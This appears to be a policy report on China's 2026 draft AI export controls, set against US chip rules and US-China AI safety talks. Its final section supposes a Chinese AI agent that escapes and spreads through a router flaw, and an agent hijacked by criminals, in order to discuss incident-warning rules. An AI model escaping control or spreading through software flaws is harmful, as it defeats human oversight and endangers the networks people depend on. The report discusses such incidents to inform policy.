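A hypothetical company in Hangzhou has a closed model with 2.5 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active for each token. The company trained it on 30 trillion tokens, none of them from core or important data, and the model is outside the world's top ten. By the usual rule of thumb, training took 6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion operations, or 9 × 10²⁴. That is less than a tenth of the draft's computation threshold, so the model is restricted only because of its parameter count.

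No US export rule covers the model itself. US law applies to the chips that run it and, if someone buys the company, to the buyer.

| What the company does | China's draft | US rules | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Sells API access in Brazil | No licence | Nothing on the service itself | Little, if the servers stay in China |
| (b) Installs the weights in a rented Malaysian data centre | Licence, possibly automatic | The data centre needs a licence above a set amount of computing power | Whether rented servers count as the company's "own cloud" |
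| (c) Publishes the weights | Automatic licence or similar for the first release, then none | Nothing | Whether officials could refuse |
| (d) Is bought by a foreign company | Registration now; later perhaps a licence | An American buyer must notify the Treasury | Whether a change of owner alone will need a licence |

**(a) API access in Brazil.** The draft would not restrict the sale as long as the servers are in China. If the company put a copy of the model on servers in São Paulo to give faster answers, it would be exporting the weights, even though its customers would notice little change. The exemption for API access would presumably not cover the move, since Beijing wants to oversee deployment on overseas servers, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews. US controls could apply too, since the November rule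 requires a licence for advanced chips going to Brazil.

The chips in Hangzhou could also create legal problems for the company. If they are smuggled H100s, the company is already part of a breach of US law. If they are Huawei's Ascend chips, BIS warned in May 2025 that using them without permission could break US rules, because Huawei had probably made them with controlled US technology.

**(b) A rented data centre in Malaysia.** Installing a restricted model abroad is an export under the draft. MOFCOM's spokesperson promised automatic licences for a company's own overseas cloud "and other" cases where the risk is fairly easy to control. The servers here belong to a Malaysian landlord, but only the Hangzhou company can log in to them, so whether the promise covers them could plausibly be read either way. Researchers at major Chinese laboratories are asking for guidance on whether the rules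 cover training or running models on foreign-owned servers abroad, according to a Reuters report summarised by EconoTimes.

If the company needs an ordinary licence, it must go through two stages under China's existing regulations on technology trade. MOFCOM has 30 working days to approve the application in principle, and the company may start serious contract negotiations only after that. Once the contract is signed, MOFCOM has another 15 working days to issue the licence. The two stages can therefore take nine weeks, not counting negotiations. That delay is more of a problem for an AI model than for a factory, because a rival model could overtake it in the meantime.

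MOFCOM's interim registration duty applies only to certain activities, and a company that puts its own weights on rented machines for its own use may be doing none of them. But if its Malaysian subsidiary runs the model, the parent has probably licensed the technology to the subsidiary and should register.

Whether the US requires a licence depends on the number of chips. At one byte per parameter, the model's weights fill 2.5 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 32 are just enough to store the model, and 40, or five standard servers, would leave some memory to run it. The November rule lets a data centre provide Chinese companies with the equivalent of 757 H100s without a licence. If the data centre already has the chips and has no other large Chinese customers, it can run 18 copies of the model without American permission, while the Hangzhou company needs Chinese permission for the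 first copy.

The company could get Beijing's easiest licensing terms by building its own computing centre in Malaysia, but this is the arrangement Washington most wants to prevent. Because the company has its headquarters in China, it would need an American licence for every advanced chip it imported, and American officials would normally refuse.

**(c) Publishing the weights.** If the earlier reading is right, the first release would need an automatic licence or something close to it, and anyone could then share the weights freely. American rules place no requirements on a Chinese company that publishes its own model.

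Publishing the weights would also affect the company's Malaysian plan, because the landlord could then download them like anyone else and the draft would no longer cover the transfer. A company that expected trouble getting an ordinary licence could therefore publish first and install later. It would lose its exclusive product, which is a major loss, but a company already inclined to open release might accept it. The draft would still control unpublished parts, such as the training code.

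**(d) A foreign buyer.** Today the company would have to register a sale to a foreign buyer even if every engineer and server stayed in Hangzhou, because the technology would have a foreign owner. Once the final catalogue takes effect, the spokesperson's test would apply. Under that test alone, a buyer who left everything in place might not need a licence. But the ministry now lists a change of owner among the "exports" that companies must register, so it may well require a licence for such a change later.

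Beijing has other ways to stop such a purchase. In April, China's planning agency prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus, citing the rules on foreign investment and data exports as well as the existing catalogue, according to Agent Phenomenology's news digest *China AI* (2026). The digest reports that Manus had developed its core technology in China and had not finished separating its Singapore headquarters from its Chinese affiliates.

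An American buyer, unlike a Japanese one, would also have to comply with a US Treasury rule that has restricted American investment in Chinese AI developers since January 2025. The rule prohibits most deals if the developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, and requires notification for smaller models above 10²³. The Hangzhou model, at 9 × 10²⁴, is just below the threshold for the ban. If the company had trained it on 34 trillion tokens instead of 30 trillion, the purchase would be illegal for an American company, even if China approved it.

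The draft would make China's standing rules on models stricter than the American ones. Now that BIS has removed its entry on model weights, an American developer with the same model could normally install it in Malaysia or publish it without a specific licence, though a Treasury-led committee could block a sale to foreigners. The American developer would not have more freedom over API access, because Washington showed in June that it could order a developer to cut off foreigners.

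### Chips are easier to control than files

Very few factories can make an advanced AI chip, and TSMC makes most of them. A server with eight H100s weighs about as much as a large refrigerator and has to pass through a port or an airport, where a customs officer can inspect it. Investigators can also trace chips through invoices and serial numbers. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people over a scheme to smuggle $170 million worth of Nvidia chips through shell companies in Thailand, as Agent Phenomenology's *China AI Watcher* (2026) reported. A bill introduced in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require tracking technology to be built into the chips, according to the newsletter AI Central.

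The Hangzhou company's weights would fit on a drive smaller than a paperback, or could be sent over a fast connection in about half an hour. When encrypted, they look like any other large file. An insider can steal the model by copying it, which leaves the company's own copy in place.

Partial enforcement therefore works better for chips than for models. If Washington stops 90% of chip smuggling, Chinese buyers get a tenth of the computing power they wanted, and the control has largely worked. Even if Beijing stops nine out of ten attempts to take a model abroad, the one that succeeds delivers the whole model, which its new owner can copy without limit.

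But controls on closed weights could achieve a good deal by delaying leaks, even if they couldn't prevent them all. Only a small number of Chinese companies train models near the thresholds, and most of their managers, engineers and computers are within reach of the Chinese authorities. Those companies already guard closed weights for commercial reasons. Delay matters because better models appear within months, so a stolen one quickly loses value. The thief also needs dozens of expensive chips to run a model of this size.

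Governments cannot enforce export controls on a model once its developer has published the weights. The exemption for public technology partly reflects this, because requiring a licence for files that thousands of people have already downloaded would burden honest companies without stopping anyone else.

MOFCOM also depends on companies to classify their own technology for registration and, later, for licences. It can read a company's announcements and test a model through its API, but it can't determine the parameter count from the model's answers. Yuyuan Tantian is more optimistic about supervision, arguing that testing a model's safety takes far less computing power than training one, so universities and government agencies can check risks themselves, especially when the weights are open. That is true of safety tests, but MOFCOM can't use them to find out whether someone has already sent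 a copy of a model abroad, for example to Singapore.

China has also made the American controls harder to enforce. Under the dual-use regulation, Chinese companies must tell MOFCOM if a foreign government asks to visit or inspect them about export controls, and they may not agree without the ministry's consent. Companies that agree without it can be fined up to 3 million yuan, or about $440,000. The American terms for selling the H200 require Chinese buyers to keep prohibited users off the chips, but a buyer would need MOFCOM's consent to let US officials check this on site.

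### A large model is not always a strong one

A chip's speed is a fairly stable measure to regulate. Engineers can calculate TPP from the design, and customers can't raise it after delivery, although they can connect more chips. A model's parameter count is just as easy to state but is a much poorer measure of what the model can do.

The Hangzhou model would need a licence although it is outside the top ten. South Reviews counts DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the top ten despite its smaller size, but that model would not need a licence if the draft had only a size threshold.

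Developers can also reduce the number of parameters in the model they export. They can train a smaller model on the large one's answers and export that instead, which may keep much of the ability. They can also remove some of a finished model's experts, often with only a modest loss of quality. Getting the Hangzhou model below 2 trillion parameters would mean cutting a little over a fifth of its parameters. Nvidia did something similar when it designed the H20 chip to stay just under the American limits.

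Computation is a somewhat better guide, but it also misleads. Qwen3-Max and Grok 4 score nearly the same, although Grok 4 was trained with far more computation. Chinese developers have learned to get more from each operation. BOFIT notes that one method is to accept less accurate calculation in exchange for speed and lower cost. The US formula for chips adjusts for this by multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The published descriptions of China's thresholds include no such adjustment, so a 4-bit operation apparently counts as much as a 16-bit one.

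The draft uses the top-ten test to cover small but capable models. One advantage of the test is that older models drop out of the top ten as newer ones overtake them, whereas a fixed threshold has to be amended. But the test is vague. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reports that the rankings may concern performance, use or efficiency. If use counts, a model could become restricted only because more people started using it.

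### China's extraterritorial rule

The dual-use regulation goes much further than the draft. Article 49 allows MOFCOM to apply Chinese export rules to transfers between two foreign countries, in the following cases:

- the product contains certain Chinese dual-use items;
- someone made it abroad with certain Chinese technology or other dual-use items;
- the item itself came from China.

*China's New Export Control Regulations* (Geopolitechs, 2024) calls Article 49 China's version of the US foreign direct product rule. The two rules are very similar, but the US rule applies to any chip that meets its conditions. Under Article 49, MOFCOM "may require" foreign companies to comply, so the provision has no effect until the ministry names the items and destinations.

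MOFCOM first did so with Notice 61 on rare earths, according to Geopolitechs. The notice's controls on Chinese rare earths passing between foreign countries took effect immediately, but the trade truce suspended the notice before its controls on foreign-made products took effect.

China has kept using this power since the suspension. Maletta and Su (2026) of SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, point out that it has since put 20 Japanese companies and seven European ones on its control list. These listings also prohibit foreigners from passing dual-use items of Chinese origin to the listed companies. A dealer in Singapore who sold such an item to one of them could therefore break Chinese law without dealing with anyone in China.

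Beijing could apply the same rule to AI. The regulation covers technologies and services as well as goods, and its definition of dual-use items includes anything that helps to raise military potential. A capable hacking agent would easily fit that definition. MOFCOM could add AI items to the dual-use list, or impose temporary controls without listing them. A temporary control lasts up to two years, and the ministry can extend it twice, for a maximum of six years.

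In its July 2025 notice of the catalogue's last revision, MOFCOM stated that any dual-use technology in the catalogue would also come under export control. The October 2026 announcement omits this sentence and cites only the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on technology trade. If the ministries restore the sentence in the final text, some of the AI entries could come under the dual-use system, which has stricter licences, heavier fines and reach outside China.

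For the Malaysian installation, this would matter after the weights had arrived. Suppose the company transfers them under licence to a Malaysian customer, who then wants to pass them to an American defence contractor. The October announcement doesn't cover that second transfer, although the original licence or contract might forbid it. Under the dual-use regulation, the customer would have had to promise not to pass the model on without MOFCOM's permission, and could be put on the control list for breaking that promise.

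China may have extended the reach of its export controls again since the 2024 regulation. Shenzhen's trade promotion centre reported in an August 2026 bulletin that a new State Council rule had widened them.

### Is China copying the United States?

Chinese officials seem likely to have borrowed from the American controls. The draft's computation threshold, 10²⁶ operations, is the same as in the American entry on model weights that BIS removed in November, and that entry also excluded weights that developers had published. The match isn't conclusive, because President Biden's 2023 order on AI and a later California law used the same figure, and Chinese officials could have found it in almost any discussion of AI regulation.

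China's wider export controls clearly imitate American law. SIPRI compares China's watchlist of foreign buyers who don't cooperate with checks to the US Unverified List, and China's Unreliable Entity List to the US Entity List. China put more than 50 entities on the Unreliable Entity List in 2025, up from four the year before. Only the United States had claimed authority over foreign re-exports before China did, and Beijing had loudly objected to the US claim. Meanwhile, China has sponsored three resolutions at the United Nations since 2021 against "undue restrictions" on peaceful technology.

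Yuyuan Tantian argues that the draft is fundamentally different from US controls. It says that Washington sorts countries by how much it trusts them, and that the chief executive of Anthropic has proposed a group of democracies that would control the AI supply chain. It says China instead regulates the act of exporting and applies the same measurable limits to everyone. Yuyuan Tantian hopes other countries will come to use China's rules as a reference.

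Unlike the American chip rules, the draft names no target country. But the main example given of American discrimination, the AI Diffusion Rule, never had much effect and is now mostly gone. The draft doesn't treat all countries alike, since members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would get easier terms. Officials who decide on ordinary licences one by one can also favour some countries without a written rule. And Beijing can single out a country under the dual-use regulation, as it did in August for drone items going to the United States.

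A stronger argument against the charge of copying is that the draft mostly covers knowledge rather than products, as MOFCOM's spokesperson told reporters, according to CCTV News. US rules cover both the chips and much of the knowledge for making them. China has also had its catalogue of technology controls since 2001, so it did not recently take the idea of such controls from the US.

The two sets of controls differ most in how they treat paid access, because the governments have different aims. Washington wants Chinese developers to have less computing power, so it had to restrict renting chips as well as buying them. Beijing wants Chinese companies to sell AI abroad while keeping the technology, and renting out models lets them do both. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura described China's approach to Reuters as keeping intellectual property and research in China while selling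 access and operations abroad.

China has copied American instruments much more than American policy. Its draft resembles the US rules on chip-design technology, or the abandoned rule on model weights, more than the ban on selling China the best chips. The two countries' policies could become more alike if the final text brings AI into the dual-use system, or if Beijing revives the idea, reported in July, of limiting foreign access to its best models.

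### Who would bear the costs?

**Chinese developers** would bear the most direct burden of the draft. DIGITIMES expects those expanding abroad to face more clearly defined restrictions (*China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents*, 2026). Clear limits are easier to plan around than unwritten ones, but the companies would still have to classify their models and agents and wait for licences. Start-ups would also find it harder to sell themselves to a foreign buyer, and investors who can't count on such a sale would pay less for a share in the company.

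The two countries' rules also combine to limit Chinese developers. A Chinese developer short of chips at home may want to rent computers abroad, but the US now restricts such rentals, and China would require a licence to put a restricted model on the rented machines. A company that trained only in China would avoid both restrictions but would still be short of chips.

**Foreign users of open-weight models** would lose little at first, but later models might not be released to them. In *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, its article on the July proposals, Gradient Flow did not expect Chinese open models to disappear but advised readers to stop taking every future release for granted. A business can cheaply reduce the risk by testing a second model as a backup.

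Customers who want to run a closed Chinese model on their own machines, such as a hospital with confidential records, are worse off, because their supplier would need an ordinary licence if the model is restricted. They could choose an open or smaller model instead, so they may end up with a somewhat worse product rather than none.

Chipmakers bear most of the commercial cost of the US controls. China's draft would cost Chinese chip designers less, because it would mainly restrict their sales of controlled designs to foreign partners, rather than their sales of finished chips.

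**Third countries** have no say in either system but would have to comply with both. Before a Chinese model can run on a cluster in Kuala Lumpur, the model's owner may need a licence from Beijing and the chips' owner may need one from Washington. Either government could block the project, and Malaysia could not overrule it. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes Gary Ng, an economist at the French bank Natixis, describing a world growing "more fragmented" in access to technology as well as in trade.

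SIPRI reports that European importers of critical materials surveyed in 2025 complained of long waits and unclear procedures for Chinese licences, and that some objected to MOFCOM asking for details of how they would use the materials and even for photographs of production lines. In some cases the licensing requirement amounted to a ban. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) warns that the draft could affect access to Chinese technology for foreign companies that depend on it, and these companies could meet the same problems. Applications for AI licences might be more sensitive than those for magnets, because Beijing would learn a good deal about a foreign bank or ministry from its reasons for wanting a model.

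## Do export controls and safety talks get in each other's way?

Export controls have not yet stopped Washington and Beijing from meeting about AI. Four times since 2023, the United States imposed a new technology control in the month before the two governments were due to discuss AI, and each time they met anyway. The controls' effect on how productive the talks are is harder to judge, because the talks have produced little so far. A warning about an AI incident would rarely need an export licence. But neither country is known to have written an exemption for such warnings, and a Chinese rule on software flaws could hold back the most useful part of a warning.

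### Why Washington kept chips out of the talks

During the September 2026 trade talks, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not up for discussion. Stanciuc notes that Beijing has sought to reopen these controls more consistently than any others. Greer explained why a few days later, calling the best chips "the crown jewels of American technology" and the way to stay ahead in AI, according to The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28* (2026).

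There was probably also a tactical reason to keep chips off the AI agenda. The AI dialogue began inside the trade negotiations, where each side expects something in return for a concession, as when both suspended export controls in 2025. If chips had been on the agenda, Beijing could have asked for more of them in exchange for an incident channel, and Washington would have made a concession to get something that it says benefits both countries.

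Beijing agreed to an AI dialogue without chips on the agenda, but it is not known to have publicly accepted their exclusion and has kept raising them elsewhere. On 6 November Vice Premier He Lifeng expressed "serious concerns" about recent American restrictions in a call with Greer and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *China, US top trade officials hold video call* (Ma, 2026). But three days later Beijing extended its suspension of penalties on 11 American entities, according to *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (Global Times, 2026).

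The exclusion separates the two subjects, but the same people still deal with both. He and Bessent led the first AI dialogue themselves, according to 央视新闻, the news service of China's state broadcaster. Whenever they meet about AI, each will know what the other's government has just done about chips.

### Do controls destroy the trust that talks need?

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, made the best-known version of this argument in September 2021, when he told the American envoy John Kerry that Washington wanted climate cooperation to be an oasis, but that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too. MOFCOM took a similar line on the November chip rule, saying it departed from what the two presidents had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

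The argument is especially strong for AI safety, because a government that describes how its models fail will worry that a hostile rival may exploit those weaknesses.

Some American arguments for the talks give Beijing grounds for that suspicion. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said in July that dialogue lets Washington see where China is going with AI and what its "successes and failures" are. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that Chu also asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chu was arguing for continuing the talks, but a Chinese official who read those remarks might decide to attend and say very little.

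One reply is that governments need crisis talks most when they don't trust each other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) titled their article *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, which puts regular contact before trust. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group suggested to Ng that the two countries start with an easier topic than AI or chips, such as farm trade, because early results could build trust.

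Removing the controls might not create much trust either. Washington's approval of H200 sales in December 2025 did not prevent the dispute over copied models in 2026. Taiwan would also remain a source of distrust whatever Washington did about chips.

### Do controls bring a rival to the table?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read June 2024 essay that the United States should first build a decisive lead in AI and then offer China a deal. Chip controls help build that lead. Aschenbrenner reasoned that once Chinese leaders saw they could not win the race, they would accept terms that limited the danger.

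China's leaders have little reason to think they have lost the AI race. The best Chinese models trail American ones by months, and Chinese companies dominate open-weight AI. China is also not rushing to buy the chips Washington offers. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200 because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

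Washington could also use the controls as leverage in a simpler way, by offering to relax them in return for safety commitments. Greer's exclusion of chip controls from the talks protects the American lead but rules out such a trade.

In 2025, export controls led the two governments to hold talks in London and later in Busan, but those talks were about the controls, not AI safety.

Concern about a new model explains the AI talks better than pressure from chip controls does. Chow reports that high-level concern rose in both countries after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and the following month the presidents agreed to start AI talks. The US had recently loosened its chip policy, so new pressure from chip controls can't explain the timing.

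### Can rivals do both at once?

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries could show how to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", according to The Straits Times. Ten days later, he said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that competition between the two countries would not affect this. The presidents had met only three days after Washington tightened its chip controls.

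That is good evidence that a new control need not prevent an agreement, but the agreement requires little of either side. AsiaOne quotes Bessent referring first to "any military decisions" and later to a "major military operation". A drone that chose its own target in a small clash would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Neither version included a way for each country to check what the other's armed forces do.

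The Cold War offers a longer test case. From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Japan and most NATO countries were members. They kept common lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses, including computers and machine tools, and any member could veto an exception.

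Washington and Moscow signed their main nuclear agreements in the same period. They banned most nuclear tests in 1963, limited missiles and missile defences in 1972, and abolished a class of missiles in 1987. Disputes over exports did not always disrupt these negotiations. In July 1978 President Jimmy Carter blocked the sale of an American computer to the Soviet news agency TASS in protest at the trials of dissidents. Negotiators kept working on the second strategic arms treaty, SALT II, and Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it eleven months later.

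In 1987 the public learned that a Norwegian company and a Toshiba subsidiary had broken CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. That December, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles.

Technology trade and arms control have also broken down together. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter tightened controls on technology exports and asked the Senate to delay its vote on the SALT II treaty, and the vote never took place. The invasion led to both decisions, so the tighter controls were not what killed the treaty.

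CoCom therefore disproves the claim that rivals can't combine controls with serious security agreements. But it is an imperfect guide to AI for three reasons:

- CoCom was thirteen years old when Washington and Moscow signed the test ban, and its basic purpose stayed the same. American chip policy has changed direction several times since 2024, so Beijing can't be sure what it will face while talks continue.
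- Satellites could count missile silos, so arms control needed less trust. Nobody can count AI models or see from space what a data centre is training.
- CoCom mostly restricted goods other than the missiles that the treaties limited. With AI, the restricted chips are also what a future agreement might need to count.

The last difference matters most if the talks become ambitious. Suppose the two governments agreed that neither would train a model above a certain size without outside testing. Inspectors would want to know how many advanced chips each company has. If a Chinese company declared smuggled chips, it would be admitting to a breach of American law and might put its other suppliers at risk. The controls would therefore give it a reason to hide chips that the inspectors needed to count. An incident channel wouldn't have this problem because it doesn't require counting chips.

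### Could controls on dangerous models help both sides?

MOFCOM says its proposed ban on exporting malicious-code technology would protect other countries as well as China. If so, an American ban on the same exports would protect China too.

The United States and the Soviet Union once acted on this logic. In 1975, a year after India tested a nuclear device, they met with five other countries in London to agree on rules for nuclear exports, forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States was working with the Soviet Union to keep nuclear technology from other countries even as it restricted technology exports to the Soviets through CoCom.

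This works only if every important supplier takes part. If Washington kept a dangerous model at home and a Chinese company published an equally capable one, the American restriction would protect nobody, and the same is true the other way round. Neither country's rules would do much to prevent this, since both would leave developers largely free to publish weights. Z.ai itself decided to delay the release of GLM-5.3 by two weeks.

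The two governments also disagree about where the danger comes from. Bessent called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that are being used in cyberattacks. On that view, Chinese AI itself is the danger, and a joint effort to keep models from third parties would not remove it.

Hacking tools look like the most promising place to start. American rules already restrict technology for certain kinds of intrusion software, and these restrictions overlap with the Chinese draft's ban on malicious code. The two sides could compare their definitions without discussing chips, though neither has announced plans to do so.

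### Controls and meetings since 2024

The table sets the main technology controls beside talks on AI and one suspension of arms-control talks.

| Date | Technology controls | Talks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2024 | US revokes some licences to supply Huawei | |
| 14 May 2024 | | First AI talks, in Geneva |
| 17 July 2024 | | China suspends arms-control talks over Taiwan |
| August 2024 | | Both sides plan a second AI round, which they never hold |
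| September 2024 | US restricts quantum computers and more chipmaking equipment | |
| 11 November 2024 | US stops TSMC from supplying Chinese customers with certain AI chips | |
| 16 November 2024 | | Biden and Xi affirm human control over nuclear weapons |
| 2–3 December 2024 | US restricts more chipmaking machines and fast memory; China bans gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the US | |
| January 2025 | US issues the AI Diffusion Rule | |
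| April 2025 | China restricts seven rare earths; US requires licences for the H20 | No government AI talks known in 2025 |
| July 2025 | China revises its technology catalogue; US lets H20 sales resume | |
| September–October 2025 | US 50% rule; Chinese rare-earth notices | |
| November 2025 | Both sides suspend those measures | |
| January 2026 | US eases the terms for H200 licences | |
| May 2026 | | Trump and Xi agree to start AI talks |
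| June 2026 | US bars foreigners from two Anthropic models for some weeks | |
| August 2026 | China restricts drone items for the US | |
| September 2026 | | First dialogue under Trump; incident channel agreed |
| 16 October 2026 | China publishes the draft | |
| 16 November 2026 | US restricts chips for data centres abroad | |
| 19 November 2026 | | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen |
| November 2026 | | AI round due; unconfirmed |

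No public evidence links the cancellation of any AI meeting to an export control. Four weeks after Washington tightened its chip controls in October 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold the Geneva talks. The talks went ahead a week after the Huawei decision, on the same day that Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and chips. Biden and Xi met in Lima five days after the order to TSMC took effect.

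In September 2026, a report about the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker added uncertainty to the coming summit, according to *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026). The summit took place on schedule.

The clearest case of talks breaking down was over Taiwan, not chips. Chinese and American officials held rare consultations on arms control and nuclear proliferation in November 2023. In July 2024, China's foreign ministry said it would not discuss another round because Washington kept selling arms to Taiwan. But six weeks later, Beijing was planning a second round of AI talks with Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser.

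Even disputes over Taiwan do not always lead Beijing to break off talks. In December 2025 Washington announced more than $11 billion of arms sales to the island, far more than the sales that preceded the 2024 suspension. Beijing imposed sanctions on American defence companies but still received Trump in May 2026. It seems to weigh breaking off talks against what it hopes to gain from the next meeting, and in 2026 it had a trade truce to protect.

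The best evidence that export controls harm safety talks comes from 2025, when the US and China had their most severe exchange of controls and held no known government talks on AI. But Trump took office that January and at first showed little interest in AI safety, which may by itself explain the lack of talks. The two governments also met repeatedly that year to discuss trade, so they were willing to talk to each other.

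American policy also limits the talks. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported. Washington would probably resist binding rules on AI even if neither country had export controls.

Several meetings have taken place under export controls, so the controls don't make talks impossible. But there are too few cases to give a good estimate of how much a new control raises the risk of cancellation. Four meetings went ahead within a month of a new American control: the Biden-Xi summit of November 2023, Geneva, Lima and Shenzhen. If each control had a 30% chance of stopping the next meeting, there would still be about a 24% chance that all four went ahead (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). If each had a 50% chance, the probability would be one in sixteen.

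The cases are not a fair sample, though even that calculation treats them as one. Governments choose when to announce controls and may hold back the most provocative ones until after a meeting. The US announced its large December 2024 package 16 days after the Lima meeting, and China released its draft three weeks after Xi's state visit. Three of the four meetings were also summits, which presidents rarely cancel over a single regulation.

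Damage may also show in what the two sides discuss. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation used part of the only AI meeting of the Biden years to protest against American restrictions. The round due in November 2026 would be a better test than another summit, because it was meant for detailed work and fell in the same month as a major chip rule. If Beijing turns out to have postponed the round over that rule, this would be the first clear case of a control stopping AI talks.

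### Could a warning itself break export rules?

A government that receives an incident warning will want to know how the model got out, what software flaw it is using and how to recognise it. Some of this is unpublished technical information, and sending technology abroad can count as an export under both countries' rules. A licence that takes weeks to get would come too late in an emergency.

Most warnings would probably escape the problem. The table takes four things that a warning might contain and assumes that nobody has published them.

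| Content | Sent from the United States | Sent from China |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, when and where | No licence | Probably not a technology export |
| The software flaw the model is using | Exempt if sent to those fixing the problem | A company may tell the software's maker but not other foreigners |
| How the model's safeguards failed | Usually no licence, unless the recipient is on a restricted list | Unclear if the draft covers the model |
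| A copy of the weights | Usually no specific licence, with the same exception | An export, needing a licence if the model is restricted |

Since 2022, US controls on intrusion software have exempted technology exchanged to respond to a cyber incident or to report a flaw to those who can fix it. Another exception lets federal agencies send controlled items abroad for authorised programmes with foreign governments, and would probably cover an official message sent through the incident channel. Neither provision was written for AI. Separate rules protect classified information, such as the results of secret tests.

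The difficulty is greater between companies. Before the September talks, Washington planned to ask AI laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, according to a Nikkei report cited by Stanciuc. But the US put Z.ai on its Entity List in January 2025. An American laboratory could therefore need a licence to send Z.ai unpublished technical details about how criminals had taken over one of its own agents.

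BIS has dealt with this problem before. After it put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, it allowed Americans to tell the company about security flaws in its equipment, because foreign telephone networks depended on that equipment. It made a narrow version permanent in 2020. A similar permission for AI incidents would be easy to write, but BIS is not known to have proposed one.

China's regulations define a technology export as a transfer abroad through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. An official warning to another government doesn't fit this definition well, so it would probably need no licence. If a Chinese developer sent its engineers' analysis to an American laboratory, that would be closer to "technical cooperation". MOFCOM's published list of the draft's exemptions and relaxations does not mention safety incidents.

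Another Chinese rule, in force since September 2021, could cause more trouble. It bars people and organisations from sharing undisclosed software flaws with anyone abroad except the maker of the affected product. If a Chinese AI agent escaped and spread through a flaw in an American company's routers, its developer could tell the router company about the flaw, but not the US cybersecurity agency or the hospitals that use the routers. The Chinese government could tell them, but it is not required to.

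MOFCOM could remove some of the doubt by exempting incident reports in the final catalogue. The rule on software flaws would need a separate change, because other ministries issued it.
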